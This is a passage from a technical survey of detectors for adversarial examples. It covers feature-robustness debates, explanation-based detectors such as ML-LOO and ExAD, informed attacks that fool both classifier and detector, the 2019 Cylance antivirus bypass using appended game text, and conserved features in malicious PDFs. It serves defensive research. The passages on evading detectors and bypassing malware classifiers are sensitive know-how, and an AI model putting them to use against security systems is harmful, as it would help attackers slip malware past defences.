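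He also called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. For example, one unit might respond to beaks, and another to both beaks and a faint speckle pattern that no real photograph contains. The two behave identically on clean photographs, so a defender who compiles a whitelist from clean data alone cannot tell them apart, however many photographs are available. This is a serious problem for lists such as AmI's and CausAdv's.

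Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether fragile features are useful beyond the task that produced them. They trained networks on robust-only and fragile-only pictures, using the usual method with labels and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a share of the score with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for fragile ones. Attacks also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. A defender who checks one network against another therefore has some reason to train the two by different methods.

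Li and colleagues also doubted that training on the robust-feature pictures produces robust networks. With a stronger set of attacks and the original budget of 0.5, they measured 18.93% accuracy, close to the original 21.85%. With a max-norm budget of 4/255, accuracy was 12.37% in one test and 3.52% in another. Crawford and colleagues found 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training, and concluded that the supposedly robust pictures still contain fragile features. A max-norm budget of 8/255 allows an overall distance of about 1.7, more than three times the original budget. The original result therefore seems to hold only up to roughly the budget Ilyas and colleagues used.

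Crawford and colleagues also measured how often attacks exploit fragile features rather than blind spots specific to one network. They attacked one network and checked whether four others, trained the same way from different random starting points, changed their answers too. With very small budgets, many successful attacks affected only the target. With larger budgets, most affected the others as well, which suggests they altered features the networks shared. Attacks built to affect only the target were easy to undo. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of those pictures returned to the right class, while 95.1% of ordinary attacked pictures kept the wrong class.

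The central finding, that ordinary networks learn useful features which small changes can reverse, still holds as of 2026, and Crawford and colleagues reproduced both experiments. Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem the finding explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, that networks store more features than they have units, so the features overlap and interfere. If that is right, even a unit that represents a sensible feature may respond to unrelated ones.

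### A detector with two internal codes

Joe, Hwang and Shin (2019) built a detector on the same idea in *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection*. They had independently run a similar experiment, training a network only on attacked pictures with wrong labels, and it classified up to 98% of real handwritten digits correctly. They concluded that attacks aimed at the same class must have something in common that a network could learn to recognise.

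The system has one variational autoencoder for each class. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it, while keeping the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution. Each picture gets a robust code and a fragile code, each eight numbers long for the digit pictures. The robust code should fit clean members of the class, and the fragile code should fit pictures from other classes that an attack has altered to be mistaken for members.

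Training is a contest between an attacker and a defender. Write P_r(x) for how well a picture fits the robust distribution of a class and P_v(x) for how well it fits the fragile one. For each class, the two sides pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

minimise over the network, maximise over the change δ: log P_r(x + δ) + log(1 − P_v(x + δ))

During training of the autoencoder for sandals, for example, the attacker alters pictures of other items until they fit the robust distribution well and the fragile one badly. The defender adds these pictures to a growing collection and retrains the autoencoder to rebuild clean sandals from the robust code and the attacked pictures from the fragile code. Training heavily penalizes attacked pictures that fit the robust distribution and clean sandals that fit the fragile one. It ends when the attacker can no longer get past the detector.

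To classify a new picture, the system computes P_r for every class and picks the class with the highest value. It then looks up P_v for that class and flags the picture if the value is much higher than it is for clean members of the class.

This method differs from a whitelist that checks what a decision rests on, because every decision here rests on the robust codes and the detector has nothing else to compare them with. The detector instead looks for a sign of attack learned from earlier ones, so, like MeetSafe, it may miss unfamiliar attacks. Joe and colleagues argue that the defender must eventually win because a finite network has a finite set of fragile features. But that set could be enormous, and retraining may create new fragile features.

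The system classified 96% to 98% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 99% for networks without the defence. The loss was small, probably in part because the tasks were easy: recognising handwritten digits, five dissimilar kinds of clothing and accessories, and the faces of cats and dogs. UnMask also benefited from dissimilar classes.

Joe and colleagues first tested their defence against attackers who knew nothing about it and prepared their images on a classifier of their own. Across four attacks on images of digits and clothing, the defence detected adversarial inputs with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.99. An earlier detector, a second classifier trained on attacked images, scored as low as 0.64.

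### The test against an informed attacker

For the informed attacks, Joe and colleagues added a term that penalises a picture whenever its P_v exceeds the average for clean members of the predicted class, and searched for the best weight for that term. They set three conditions for success:

1. The picture's P_v is below the average for clean members of the class, so that it gets past the detector.
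2. Its P_r is above the average for clean members, so that the classification looks convincing.
3. The picture still shows what it originally showed.

Using only the first two conditions, the researchers measured attack success as the max-norm budget grew. Success rose with the budget for every attack except the single-step one, though more gradually than it did against the earlier detector. It was lower on images of cats and dogs. The researchers suggest that these images have subtler robust features, but the attacker's search may also have worked less well.

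They also ran an informed version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, with no fixed budget. The table shows how often the attack met the first two conditions. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Pictures | Attack used in training | Success rate | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Many small steps with momentum | 32% | 45 |
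| Digits | Carlini and Wagner | 28% | 48 |
| Clothing | Many small steps with momentum | 18% | 43 |
| Clothing | Carlini and Wagner | 19% | 38 |

The conditions behind these low rates are so strict that many clean pictures would fail them too. If scores are spread evenly around their averages, half of clean pictures fail each condition. If the two scores are also independent, only a quarter of clean pictures pass both, which is about the attacker's success rate. A detector with a practical false positive rate would have to let through many of the attacks that count as failures here.

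The search also seems to have missed successful attacks. An attacker with no limit on the change could always meet the first two conditions by replacing the picture with a real one of another class that has good scores. The success rate of 18% to 32% therefore reflects the limits of this search as well as the strength of the defence. MeetSafe's informed tests had the same problem.

*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) used a more practical threshold. One network groups the clean pictures of each class around that class's own centre and successful attacks around an additional centre. The detector flags a picture that lies too far from the centre of its predicted class, with the limit set so that it flags 1% of clean pictures. The training attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.3 for digits and 0.03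 for CIFAR-10. In tests with seven attacks, including informed ones, the detector reduced the worst-case success rate by up to 45% on digits and 27% on CIFAR-10 compared with earlier detectors.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

The most interesting result of the 2019 test concerns the third condition. When informed attacks got past the detector, the pictures often looked different to a person too. Digits gained or lost strokes, and sneakers turned into sandals of a similar style. Cats gained the big noses and long snouts of dogs, while their fur brightness and the angle of their faces stayed about the same. Attacks on the earlier detectors changed the content much less. Joe and colleagues concluded that an attacker can't get past their detector without changing what the picture shows, in which case the attack has failed.

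The change in content is good evidence that the robust codes capture something people also see, since an attacker who only had to fool fragile features would have no reason to add a snout to the image. But the attack budgets were very large. The digit and clothing examples use a max-norm budget of 0.5, enough to erase any picture, and the cat and dog examples use 0.3. Budgets this large allow large visible changes against any classifier. A stronger test would show that attacks with small budgets fail, and that those with larger budgets succeed only once they change the content.

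Whether the altered pictures still count as adversarial depends on what makes a label correct. A handwritten digit's label depends on how it looks, so if an attacker redraws a 4 until everyone reads it as a 9, the classifier is right to answer "9". The correct label for a medical scan depends on the patient's actual condition. If an attacker draws a convincing tumour on the scan of a patient without cancer, a cancer diagnosis is wrong even if every doctor would agree with it. The same goes for a photograph offered as proof of identity. In such cases the attack has succeeded, and a detector that treats only human-visible features as trusted won't catch it.

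This problem also arises with small budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures that their best network got wrong under attack with a budget of 8/255. The team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. Excluding these raised the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest were ambiguous, and the best response to those may be to flag them instead of naming a class.

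Bartoldson and colleagues counted the pictures whose content had changed, but their panel was only three team members. Joe and colleagues relied on examples and didn't report how many successful attacks changed the content. They could have measured this by showing the pictures to people who didn't know the original labels, and counting an attack as successful when those people still gave the original answer.

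## Detectors that compare a decision's explanation with normal explanations

A detector can compute the attributions of all the features for one decision, which together form its explanation, and check whether they resemble the explanations the classifier produces on clean data. This is a softer form of whitelist than a list of trusted features, because a decision may rest on any feature as long as the attributions form a familiar pattern.

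These detectors don't require anyone to label object parts, such as beaks and wheels, or decide which features are robust. But they work only if attacking the classifier changes the explanation and an attacker who knows about the detector can't change it back.

### Measuring how widely the scores spread

The simplest detector of this kind reduces an explanation to how widely its scores vary. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, noticed that on small colour photographs the scores vary much more after an attack than before it. They use the removal method of attribution, also called leave-one-out, so the score φᵢ of feature i is the fall in the chosen class's probability when the detector sets that feature to 0. The spread is the interquartile range (IQR) of these scores:

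IQR = Q₇₅(φ₁, …, φ_d) − Q₂₅(φ₁, …, φ_d)

Three quarters of the scores are at or below Q₇₅, and one quarter are at or below Q₂₅. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and a third measure of spread, but the IQR did slightly better. The detector flags a picture whose spread is above a threshold.

They suspect that attacks leave a picture in an unstable region, where small changes easily alter the classifier's output. A made-up classifier with eight features shows how that would widen the spread of the removal scores. Each feature adds a number to a score s, and the probability of the chosen class is 1/(1 + e^−s). The interquartile range (IQR) of the eight removal scores is the gap between the second-lowest and the sixth-lowest.

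| Picture | What the features add to s | Probability | Second-lowest φ | Sixth-lowest φ | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Attacked | −0.8, −0.7, −0.5, −0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 0.55 | −0.161 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| Attacked, pushed further | −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 | 0.99 | −0.001 | 0.013 | 0.014 |

The features' contributions to s vary by similar amounts in the first two rows, yet the IQR is about 25 times larger in the second. Nearly all of that difference comes from the probability. The curve is steep near 0.5, so removing any feature changes the probability a lot, and almost flat near 1. The spread here therefore mainly measures how near the picture is to the boundary between classes. An unaltered but ambiguous picture would also have a wide spread, and an attacker can get a normal spread by pushing the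 picture further into the wrong class, as in the last row.

Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in real networks. Their solution, the "ML" (multi-layer) in ML-LOO, is to look at earlier layers as well. When an attack makes the classifier confident of a wrong answer, they argue, the network's internal activity drifts away from that of the original picture gradually, layer by layer, so some neurons in the middle layers should still show signs of uncertainty. For each neuron n in the chosen layers, with activity fₙ, the score of feature i is

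φₙ,ᵢ = fₙ(x) − fₙ(x with xᵢ set to 0)

Each neuron then has its own IQR, and the detector flags the picture if a weighted sum is too high:

Σₙ wₙ · IQR(φₙ,₁, …, φₙ,d) > τ

A logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, learns the weights from 1,000 adversarial pictures and the 1,000 clean ones they came from, so ML-LOO needs examples of attacks. The extra layers require no extra runs of the network, but the method is still slow because it runs the network once for each feature. A CIFAR-10 picture takes 3,072 runs, and a typical ImageNet input takes about 150,000. To reduce the number of runs, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring only a random sample of pixels.

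ML-LOO checks how stable a decision is, but not which features it rests on. Shuffling the scores among the pixels would leave every IQR unchanged, so the detector could give the same result for a bird that the classifier recognised by its beak and one that it recognised by the sky.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

When the training and test attacks matched, ML-LOO had an AUC of 1.000 against all six attacks on handwritten digits, and between 0.981 and 0.999 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 86% of Carlini and Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet, but only 33% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. Allowing 10% false positives raised the CIFAR-100 detection rate to 92%.

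Even these false positive rates may be too low, because the clean test set contained only pictures that the classifier got right. Pictures that it gets wrong are more likely to be near a decision boundary, where spreads are wide. The published results for CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet classifier also contain an error. The figures for three of the attacks are identical to those for the other three, for every detector and threshold, so at least half of them must be copies.

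Results were much worse when the training and test attacks differed. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with ResNet. "Mixed" means the attacker varied the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | The same | 0.995 | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner, mixed | The same | 0.840 | 42% |
| Carlini and Wagner, mixed | Low confidence only | 0.711 | 21% |
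| Carlini and Wagner, mixed | High confidence only | 0.988 | 94% |
| Carlini and Wagner | FGSM | 0.796 | 14% |
| FGSM | The same | 0.997 | 99% |

The ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack in the first row appears to be the same as the low-confidence attack in the third, since another detector has identical scores on both. If so, ML-LOO detected 98% of these attacks after training on them alone, but 21% after training on a range of attacks that included similar ones. Attacks near the decision boundary and attacks far beyond it seem to change explanations in different ways, and it is hard to detect both with one set of weights.

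As Yang and colleagues emphasise, ML-LOO still beat three earlier detectors on the mixed attacks. But these were not hard to beat, since the best of them had an AUC of only 0.649 on the mixed Carlini and Wagner attack.

### An attacker with full access to ML-LOO

The first version of the paper, from 2019, had no informed attacker. The published version added one, who knows the classifier and every detail of the detector, and searches for a picture that minimises

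size of the change + c₁ · (classifier's preference for the right class) + c₂ · (detector's score above its threshold)

For each picture, Yang and colleagues raised c₂ until the detector no longer flagged the result, then checked whether the classifier still misclassified it. They set the detector's threshold to give 5% false positives. The last column below shows the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

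| Detector | Fooled the classifier | Got past the detector | Did both | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 100% | 0.31 |
| Output only, standard deviation | 93% | 100% | 93% | 0.43 |
| Several layers, standard deviation | 52% | 100% | 52% | 1.23 |
| Several layers, IQR (the full ML-LOO) | 58% | 78% | 36% | 1.07 |

Checking several layers clearly helps. When the detector checked only the output, nearly every attack succeeded with a slightly larger change, as the eight-feature example suggests. Against the full detector, only 36% of attacks succeeded, and the changes were more than three times as large. These changes were still small, since a distance of 1.07 spread over 3,072 numbers is about 5 steps out of 255 per number.

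The 36% success rate probably underestimates what an informed attacker could do. The IQR isn't differentiable, so the attacker optimized against the standard deviation instead, assuming the scores were normally distributed. When the detector itself used the standard deviation, which the attacker could optimize against directly, 52% of attacks succeeded. Much of the gap may therefore come from a weaker attack rather than a better detector. Even a 36% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying.

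### Signatures from SHAP values

A detector can also keep track of which feature received which score. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) does this with SHAP values for the neurons in the layer just before the output. Its CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 such neurons and ten classes. Each neuron gets a score for every class, so each picture has a "signature" of 640 numbers. The signature for a handwritten digit has 1,280. A small neural network learns to tell the signatures of clean pictures from those of attacked ones.

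Fidel and colleagues expected this to work because attacks mostly flip fragile features and leave robust ones alone, which should produce an unusual mixture of features. In one of their examples, an attacker has altered a photograph of a car so that the classifier calls it a cat. The altered photograph's signature keeps two of five distinctive rows found in the signatures of clean cars and has part of a cluster found in those of cats. They suggest that the two surviving rows are robust car features, though they call this speculation.

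The AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on the digits. It was almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.973, when the test attack was left out of training. This seems better than ML-LOO's results on unfamiliar attacks, but the test was also easier. Each test left out only one combination of attack method and distance measure, so closely related attacks usually stayed in the training set.

Fidel and colleagues left informed attacks to future work, noting that they wouldn't be trivial because the SHAP computation isn't differentiable. An attacker may not need to differentiate it, because the signature depends on the picture only through the activity of the neurons in that one layer. A picture that produces the same activity there as a photo of a real cat also produces a cat's signature. The control pictures in Ilyas and colleagues' robust-feature experiment similarly reproduced other pictures' activity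 in an ordinary network, yet still tended to look like the pictures they started from.

It's also unclear how much the explanation helps the detector. Only one layer separates these neurons from the output, and in a linear layer a neuron's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activity and its average activity. If we ignore the final conversion to probabilities, the 640 SHAP values hold the same information as the 64 activities. Training the same detector on the raw activities would have shown whether SHAP helps.

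Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, trained a detector using only clean pictures. For each digit, a separate autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild the pictures' gradient maps. If it rebuilds a new picture's map badly, the detector flags the picture. With each pixel changed by at most 0.1, the average AUC was 0.958 against FGSM and 0.994 against two multi-step attacks. They tested only handwritten digits, and only attackers who didn't know about the detector.

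### Checking five explanations at once

Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) assume that an informed attacker can fake any one explanation, so their detector, ExAD, checks explanations from five methods. Two of them, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, use gradients directly. The other three, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution, start at the output and pass credit back through the network one layer at a time, each with its own rule for dividing it. They also tried the plain gradient, which Ko and Lim used, but dropped it because it performed unacceptably on their validation data.

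ExAD uses five explanation methods and has a small checking network for each combination of class and method, so ten classes need fifty networks. One version trains these networks on explanations of both clean and attacked pictures, while the other uses autoencoders trained only on explanations of clean pictures. When the classifier assigns a picture to a class, each of that class's five networks checks one explanation, and ExAD flags the picture if any network marks its explanation as abnormal.

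Such a strict rule could produce many false positives, because each autoencoder adds its own. To prevent this, Vardhan and colleagues set each autoencoder's threshold to flag at most 0.2% of clean validation pictures, which limits the five together to about 1%. On test pictures, the false positive rate was between 0.62% and 1.08% across the two versions of the detector and three data sets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). When the attacker didn't know about the detector, both versions caught 98% to 100% of the pictures from each of six attacks.

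ExAD's false positive rate is roughly a tenth of those reported for AmI and UnMask. If attacks were as rare as in the earlier examples, about nine in ten of its alarms would still be false.

Two of the six attacks were unusually easy to detect because they used a max-norm budget of 0.3 even on CIFAR-10, almost ten times the usual 8/255. But ExAD also caught nearly all the pictures from the Carlini and Wagner attacks, which look for small changes. When Vardhan and colleagues trained the first version on just one of those attacks, it still caught between 86% and 100% of the pictures from each of the six.

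### Whether an explanation points to what the attacker changed

It seems natural to expect the explanation of a wrong decision to point to the features that the attacker altered. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, tested this on eight classifiers, seven for malware and one for handwritten digits. They knew which features the attack had changed, and used two explanation methods to score them. For malware they used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on variations of the input, and for digits they used SHAP. With two classes, their measure is

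precision = (changed features that the explanation counts against the right class) ÷ (all changed features)

A sample counts as "highly correlated", in a loose sense, if its precision is above one half, meaning that the explanation attributes the mistake to most of the changed features. On average, 55% of a classifier's adversarial samples met this threshold, and the other 45% had low correlation. An average of 36% of the changes counted towards the right answer.

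The averages combine widely different results. For two classifiers that use fixed properties of a program file, such as its size and imported functions, 95% and 97% of samples were highly correlated. For the five that use a record of what the program did when it ran, the figure was 33% to 67%, and for digits it was 44%.

Low correlation could mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly identifies changes that didn't help the attack. These attacks were crude enough to make many such changes. The malware attack added features until the classifier's decision changed, and the digit attack put random noise in the background.

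Amich and Eshete ran a second experiment that helps to separate the two possibilities. The attacker changed only features that scored as supporting the right answer in the explanation of the original input. The classifiers' average accuracy under attack fell from 21% to 8%, and the share of highly correlated samples rose from 55% to 81%. So the explanations were informative, and many of the changes in the first experiment had been useless. But for two classifiers built from many decision trees, the share rose only to about 48%, even though every change was based on the explanation. Amich and Eshete attribute the remaining mismatch to the limited accuracy and stability of LIME and SHAP. Interactions between features could also be responsible, since the scores for the original input may no longer apply once several features have changed.

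The 45% result is less damaging to the detectors in this section than it looks, because they need the explanation only to look unusual, not to locate the changes. An explanation that fails to locate the changes can still be unusual in a consistent way. The study does give analysts a reason not to read the flagged features as a record of what the attacker did.

### Changing the explanation and keeping the answer

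The more serious problem is an attacker who chooses the explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, assumed an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the explanation method. The attack searches for a picture that minimises

(loss for the chosen wrong class) + λ · ‖explanation of x − chosen explanation‖²

while keeping the change within the perturbation budget. The number λ sets how much the explanation matters relative to the answer.

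Zhang and colleagues attacked four types of explanation, and following the slope of this formula often failed until they adapted the method. For gradient explanations, for example, the attacker needs the slope of a slope. This is zero almost everywhere in most image networks, because their units respond in straight-line segments, so they replaced the segments with a smooth curve during the search. Another type of explanation finds the important region by running its own search, so the attack alternates between updating that region and updating the picture.

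"Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire" reports that an attacker could choose both a classifier's answer and the explanation for it, including for a classifier that diagnoses skin cancer. In the paper's examples, the classifier gives a wrong answer while the map of important pixels looks almost the same as it did before the attack. The paper says this is possible partly because an explanation captures only some of what the classifier does, and the attacker can use the rest.

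A detector such as ExAD compares each explanation with those of the predicted class, so its attacker has to imitate a real member of that class. Vardhan and colleagues built this attack in two stages. They began with pictures that already fooled the classifier, then altered them further to minimise

‖explanation of x″ − explanation of a real picture‖² + γ · ‖output for x″ − output for x′‖²

where x′ is the picture after the first stage and x″ is the final one. The second term keeps the classifier's output where it was. Depending on the data and the explanation method, 82% to 99% of the pictures kept their wrong answer. When the attack targeted the gradient multiplied by the input, the network that checks that explanation caught only 19% of them. So the attack had made the explanation look normal with the prediction almost fixed.

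An attacker can also cause false alarms by making a small change to a legitimate picture that leaves the answer correct but makes the explanation abnormal. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that ExAD would flag such pictures, which is a problem if the system is supposed to tolerate changes of that size.

Sensitive explanations help the defender when the attacker doesn't know about the detector, because the attack disturbs the explanation by accident and the detector picks that up. An attacker who does know can use the same sensitivity to restore a normal explanation with a small additional change. Yang and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity may come from the classifier rather than the explanation method, because other researchers have found steadier gradient explanations in adversarially trained networks. They expect ML-LOO to be more robust on such networks but didn't test this.

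### What an attribution can't establish

Theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues show that part of the gap between explanation and behaviour would remain even without manipulation. For example, suppose two models each take one input, x, and we explain their outputs at x = 1 relative to a reference point of 0. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions must add up to the total change in output, so both methods give the single feature an attribution of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in x raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

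Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, with more features, infinitely many pairs of models share an attribution but respond to a change in the input in arbitrarily different ways. Conversely, for any two different attributions, there are models that have them but respond identically. The plain gradient does better for very small changes. In the example, it is 1 for model A and −2 for model B. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for very small changes, because their scores also depend on what the model does near the reference point, which may be far from the input.

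The detectors could still work despite these theorems, because a detector compares many attributions from one fixed network and needs only a statistical difference between clean and attacked inputs. But the theorems imply that a SHAP signature can be normal when the decision doesn't depend on the usual features in the usual way, and abnormal when it does.

The theorems don't cover ML-LOO's scores, because removal scores need not add up to the total change. Each score directly measures how the network's output changes when one number is set to zero, much like the repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

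When a defender retrains a classifier, the order in which its explanations rank features can change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof was checked in the Lean programming language. Two correlated features can stand in for each other, so which one matters more may differ between equally good models. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change with the model, so it isn't stable. The ranking can stay stable only by leaving some pairs unranked, which makes it incomplete.

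Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so this probably applies to most image classifiers. It does little harm to a detector for one fixed network. But after retraining, normal explanations may follow a different pattern, which the defender would have to learn.

### How far ExAD's ensemble answers these objections

Zhang and colleagues found that a picture made to fool one type of explanation rarely fools the others, and suggested combining several types as a defence, which ExAD does. The table shows how often the whole ensemble caught pictures from the two-stage attack, which imitates one explanation at a time.

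| Explanation that the attacker imitated | How it works | ExAD's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Uses gradients directly | 99.67% |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | Uses gradients directly | 98.94% |
| Guided backpropagation | Passes credit back | 91.55% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Passes credit back | 90.11% |
| Pattern attribution | Passes credit back | 88.61% |

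Against this attacker, a detector that relied only on the gradient multiplied by the input would have caught 19% of the pictures designed to fool it, while the ensemble caught nearly 99%.

The five explanations are not fully independent, however. The network for guided backpropagation caught only 18% of the pictures aimed at layer-wise relevance propagation. Attacks on either of the two gradient-based methods also carried over to the other. But the networks for the three methods that pass credit back each caught more than 85% of the pictures aimed at either gradient-based method. An attacker may therefore have to fool two kinds of explanation instead of five.

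Vardhan and colleagues tried to imitate all five explanations in one search and failed. In one version, all five had to match the same target map, which made no significant difference to the results. In another, each had its own target, but the explanations barely moved towards their targets and the graphics card often ran out of memory. They conclude that a joint attack is considerably harder, but acknowledge that better ones may follow. Running out of memory is weak evidence of security, and they don't report the obvious intermediate attack, which would imitate one explanation of each kind.

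Their attacker also tried to fool the checking network indirectly, by imitating the explanation of a real picture. An informed attacker, who knows the checking networks too, could search directly for a picture that all five accept. This requirement is less strict than copying five maps exactly, because the networks have to accept a wide range of normal explanations.

An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even with the indirect attack. At a detection rate of 88.61%, about one picture in nine gets through. If attempts with different starting pictures are independent, the attacker has an even chance of success after about six. AmI took a median of 25 attempts to beat, though the attacker made no effort to evade it. Against attackers of that kind, ExAD missed none of roughly 1,200 pictures of digits and clothing.

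## Malware detection: trusted features that attackers can add, and features they cannot remove

An attacker who alters a picture can usually make any pixel lighter or darker. Someone who alters malware (software written to do harm) has less freedom, because the program must still steal the passwords or encrypt the disk afterwards. But the changes don't need to be small, since nobody looks at the contents of a program file, and the attacker can add as much harmless material as they like. The malware attack in Amich and Eshete's study worked this way.

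A defender can therefore separate features that an attacker can easily add to a file from features that are hard to remove without breaking the program. A commercial antivirus product proved vulnerable in 2019 because its model relied on features that anyone could add.

### A model that favoured one video game

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance, used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or harmless. On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber reported that the model was strongly biased towards a particular video game. When they added text from the game's program to malicious files, the product usually classified them as safe. According to their summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, this worked for all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

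The bias seems to have come from an attempt to avoid false positives. Antivirus companies often whitelist programs known to be safe, rather than features. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's program files, perhaps because the model would otherwise have flagged them. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that publishes software vulnerabilities, is less specific. Its notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), describes a combination of models in which some uncommon design choices created a whitelisting function. Either way, the product recognised the trusted program by features that attackers could copy into other files.

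Cylance disputed the label "universal bypass" and reported a 50% success rate in its own tests, whereas CERT/CC gave the reported rate as about 85%. The tests may have used different files. CERT/CC concluded that, at either rate, an attacker would need little effort and would not have to rewrite the malware. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing before telling Cylance. Skylight did leave the game's name out of its public report.

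Cylance began sending customers a patch on 21 July. The patch added controls against tampering to the part of the product that reads files, removed the features Cylance considered easiest to manipulate, and changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight. This last change resembles the detectors in earlier sections because it checks what a decision rests on. Cylance called the problem "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the specific text Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still left room for tampering. It advised customers to keep other layers of protection. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), a US government alert, referred readers to the CERT/CC notice.

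### Evidence of innocence and evidence of guilt

Before the attack, text from the game may well have been strong evidence that a file was safe. Suppose it appears in 1 in 1,000 harmless files and 1 in 100,000 malicious ones, making it a hundred times more common in harmless files. If only 1% of malware authors start adding the text, it becomes ten times more common in malicious files than in harmless ones, and is then evidence that a file is malicious.

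A feature that the attack needs can't lose its value in this way, because malware authors can't stop using it. But it must also be rare in harmless files to be good evidence that a file is malicious. Processor instructions, for example, appear in every working program, whether malicious or harmless.

Evidence that a program is harmless can also be reliable if attackers can't add it. A digital signature from Microsoft shows that Microsoft approved a program, and a malware author can't normally obtain one. The text from the game was unreliable evidence because attackers could add it to malware. A defender therefore needs features that indicate malware and are hard to remove, or features that indicate a harmless program and are hard to add.

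### Finding what a malicious PDF needs

Experiments can partly determine which features an attack needs. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017; presented at USENIX Security 2019), Tong, Li and colleagues developed an automatic test for identifying these features in malicious PDFs. They define a conserved feature as one that an attacker can't change on its own without disabling the attack.

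A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, arranged in a tree. The detectors SL2013 and Hidost use the paths through this tree as features. For instance, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document. Each feature is 1 if its path is present and 0 otherwise.

For each malicious file, the test has three stages:

1. Delete the objects at one path, rebuild the file, and open it in a sandbox, an isolated system that watches for harmful behaviour. If the file still does harm, the path isn't conserved.
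2. Put the remaining candidates through a second test, in which an object from a harmless PDF replaces the original. If the file still does harm, the path isn't conserved.
3. Combine the results for all the malicious files into one list. A path stays on the list unless the number of files that could do without it is at least three times the number that needed it. When a path comes off the list, so do any paths that depend on it.

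This left 8 of 6,087 features for SL2013 and 7 of 961 for Hidost. Tong and colleagues used a similar procedure and found 4 of 135 for a version of PDFRate, a detector that counts keywords and other contents of the file. Half of the 8 SL2013 features concern JavaScript, the scripting language that many malicious PDFs use. The rest include the path to the document's pages, which the attack needs but which does not distinguish malicious PDFs from harmless ones, since both have pages.

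The rule for combining results across files is lenient, since a feature can stay on the list even if nearly three quarters of the files tested for it don't need it. The definition also covers only changes to one feature at a time, so an attacker might still be able to replace one way of starting a script with another.

Statistical selection alone would have missed most of the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three of them were conserved. The classifier had to use 510 features before it included all eight conserved features. Many features that predict malware well reflect the habits of the people who write it, such as leaving the document's author field empty, and are easy to change.

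### Holding those features fixed during training

The most direct way to use the list is to train a classifier on the conserved features alone, as Tong and colleagues did with SL2013's eight. They then attacked this classifier with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, keeps the versions that the classifier scores as least suspicious, and uses the sandbox to check that they still do harm. EvadeML tried up to 20 generations of 48 variants, or roughly a thousand attempts per file, and failed to evade the classifier with any of the 100 test files.

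However, the eight features were too few for ordinary use. With the threshold set to flag 4% of harmless PDFs, the classifier missed 11% of malicious ones. A rule that flagged every PDF with JavaScript had the same false positive rate and missed 14%.

Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the list during training instead. They started with a classifier f, where a higher score means more suspicious, and simulated attacks on it by changing the features of known malicious files. For a malicious file with features m, the simulated attacker looks for new features x that minimise

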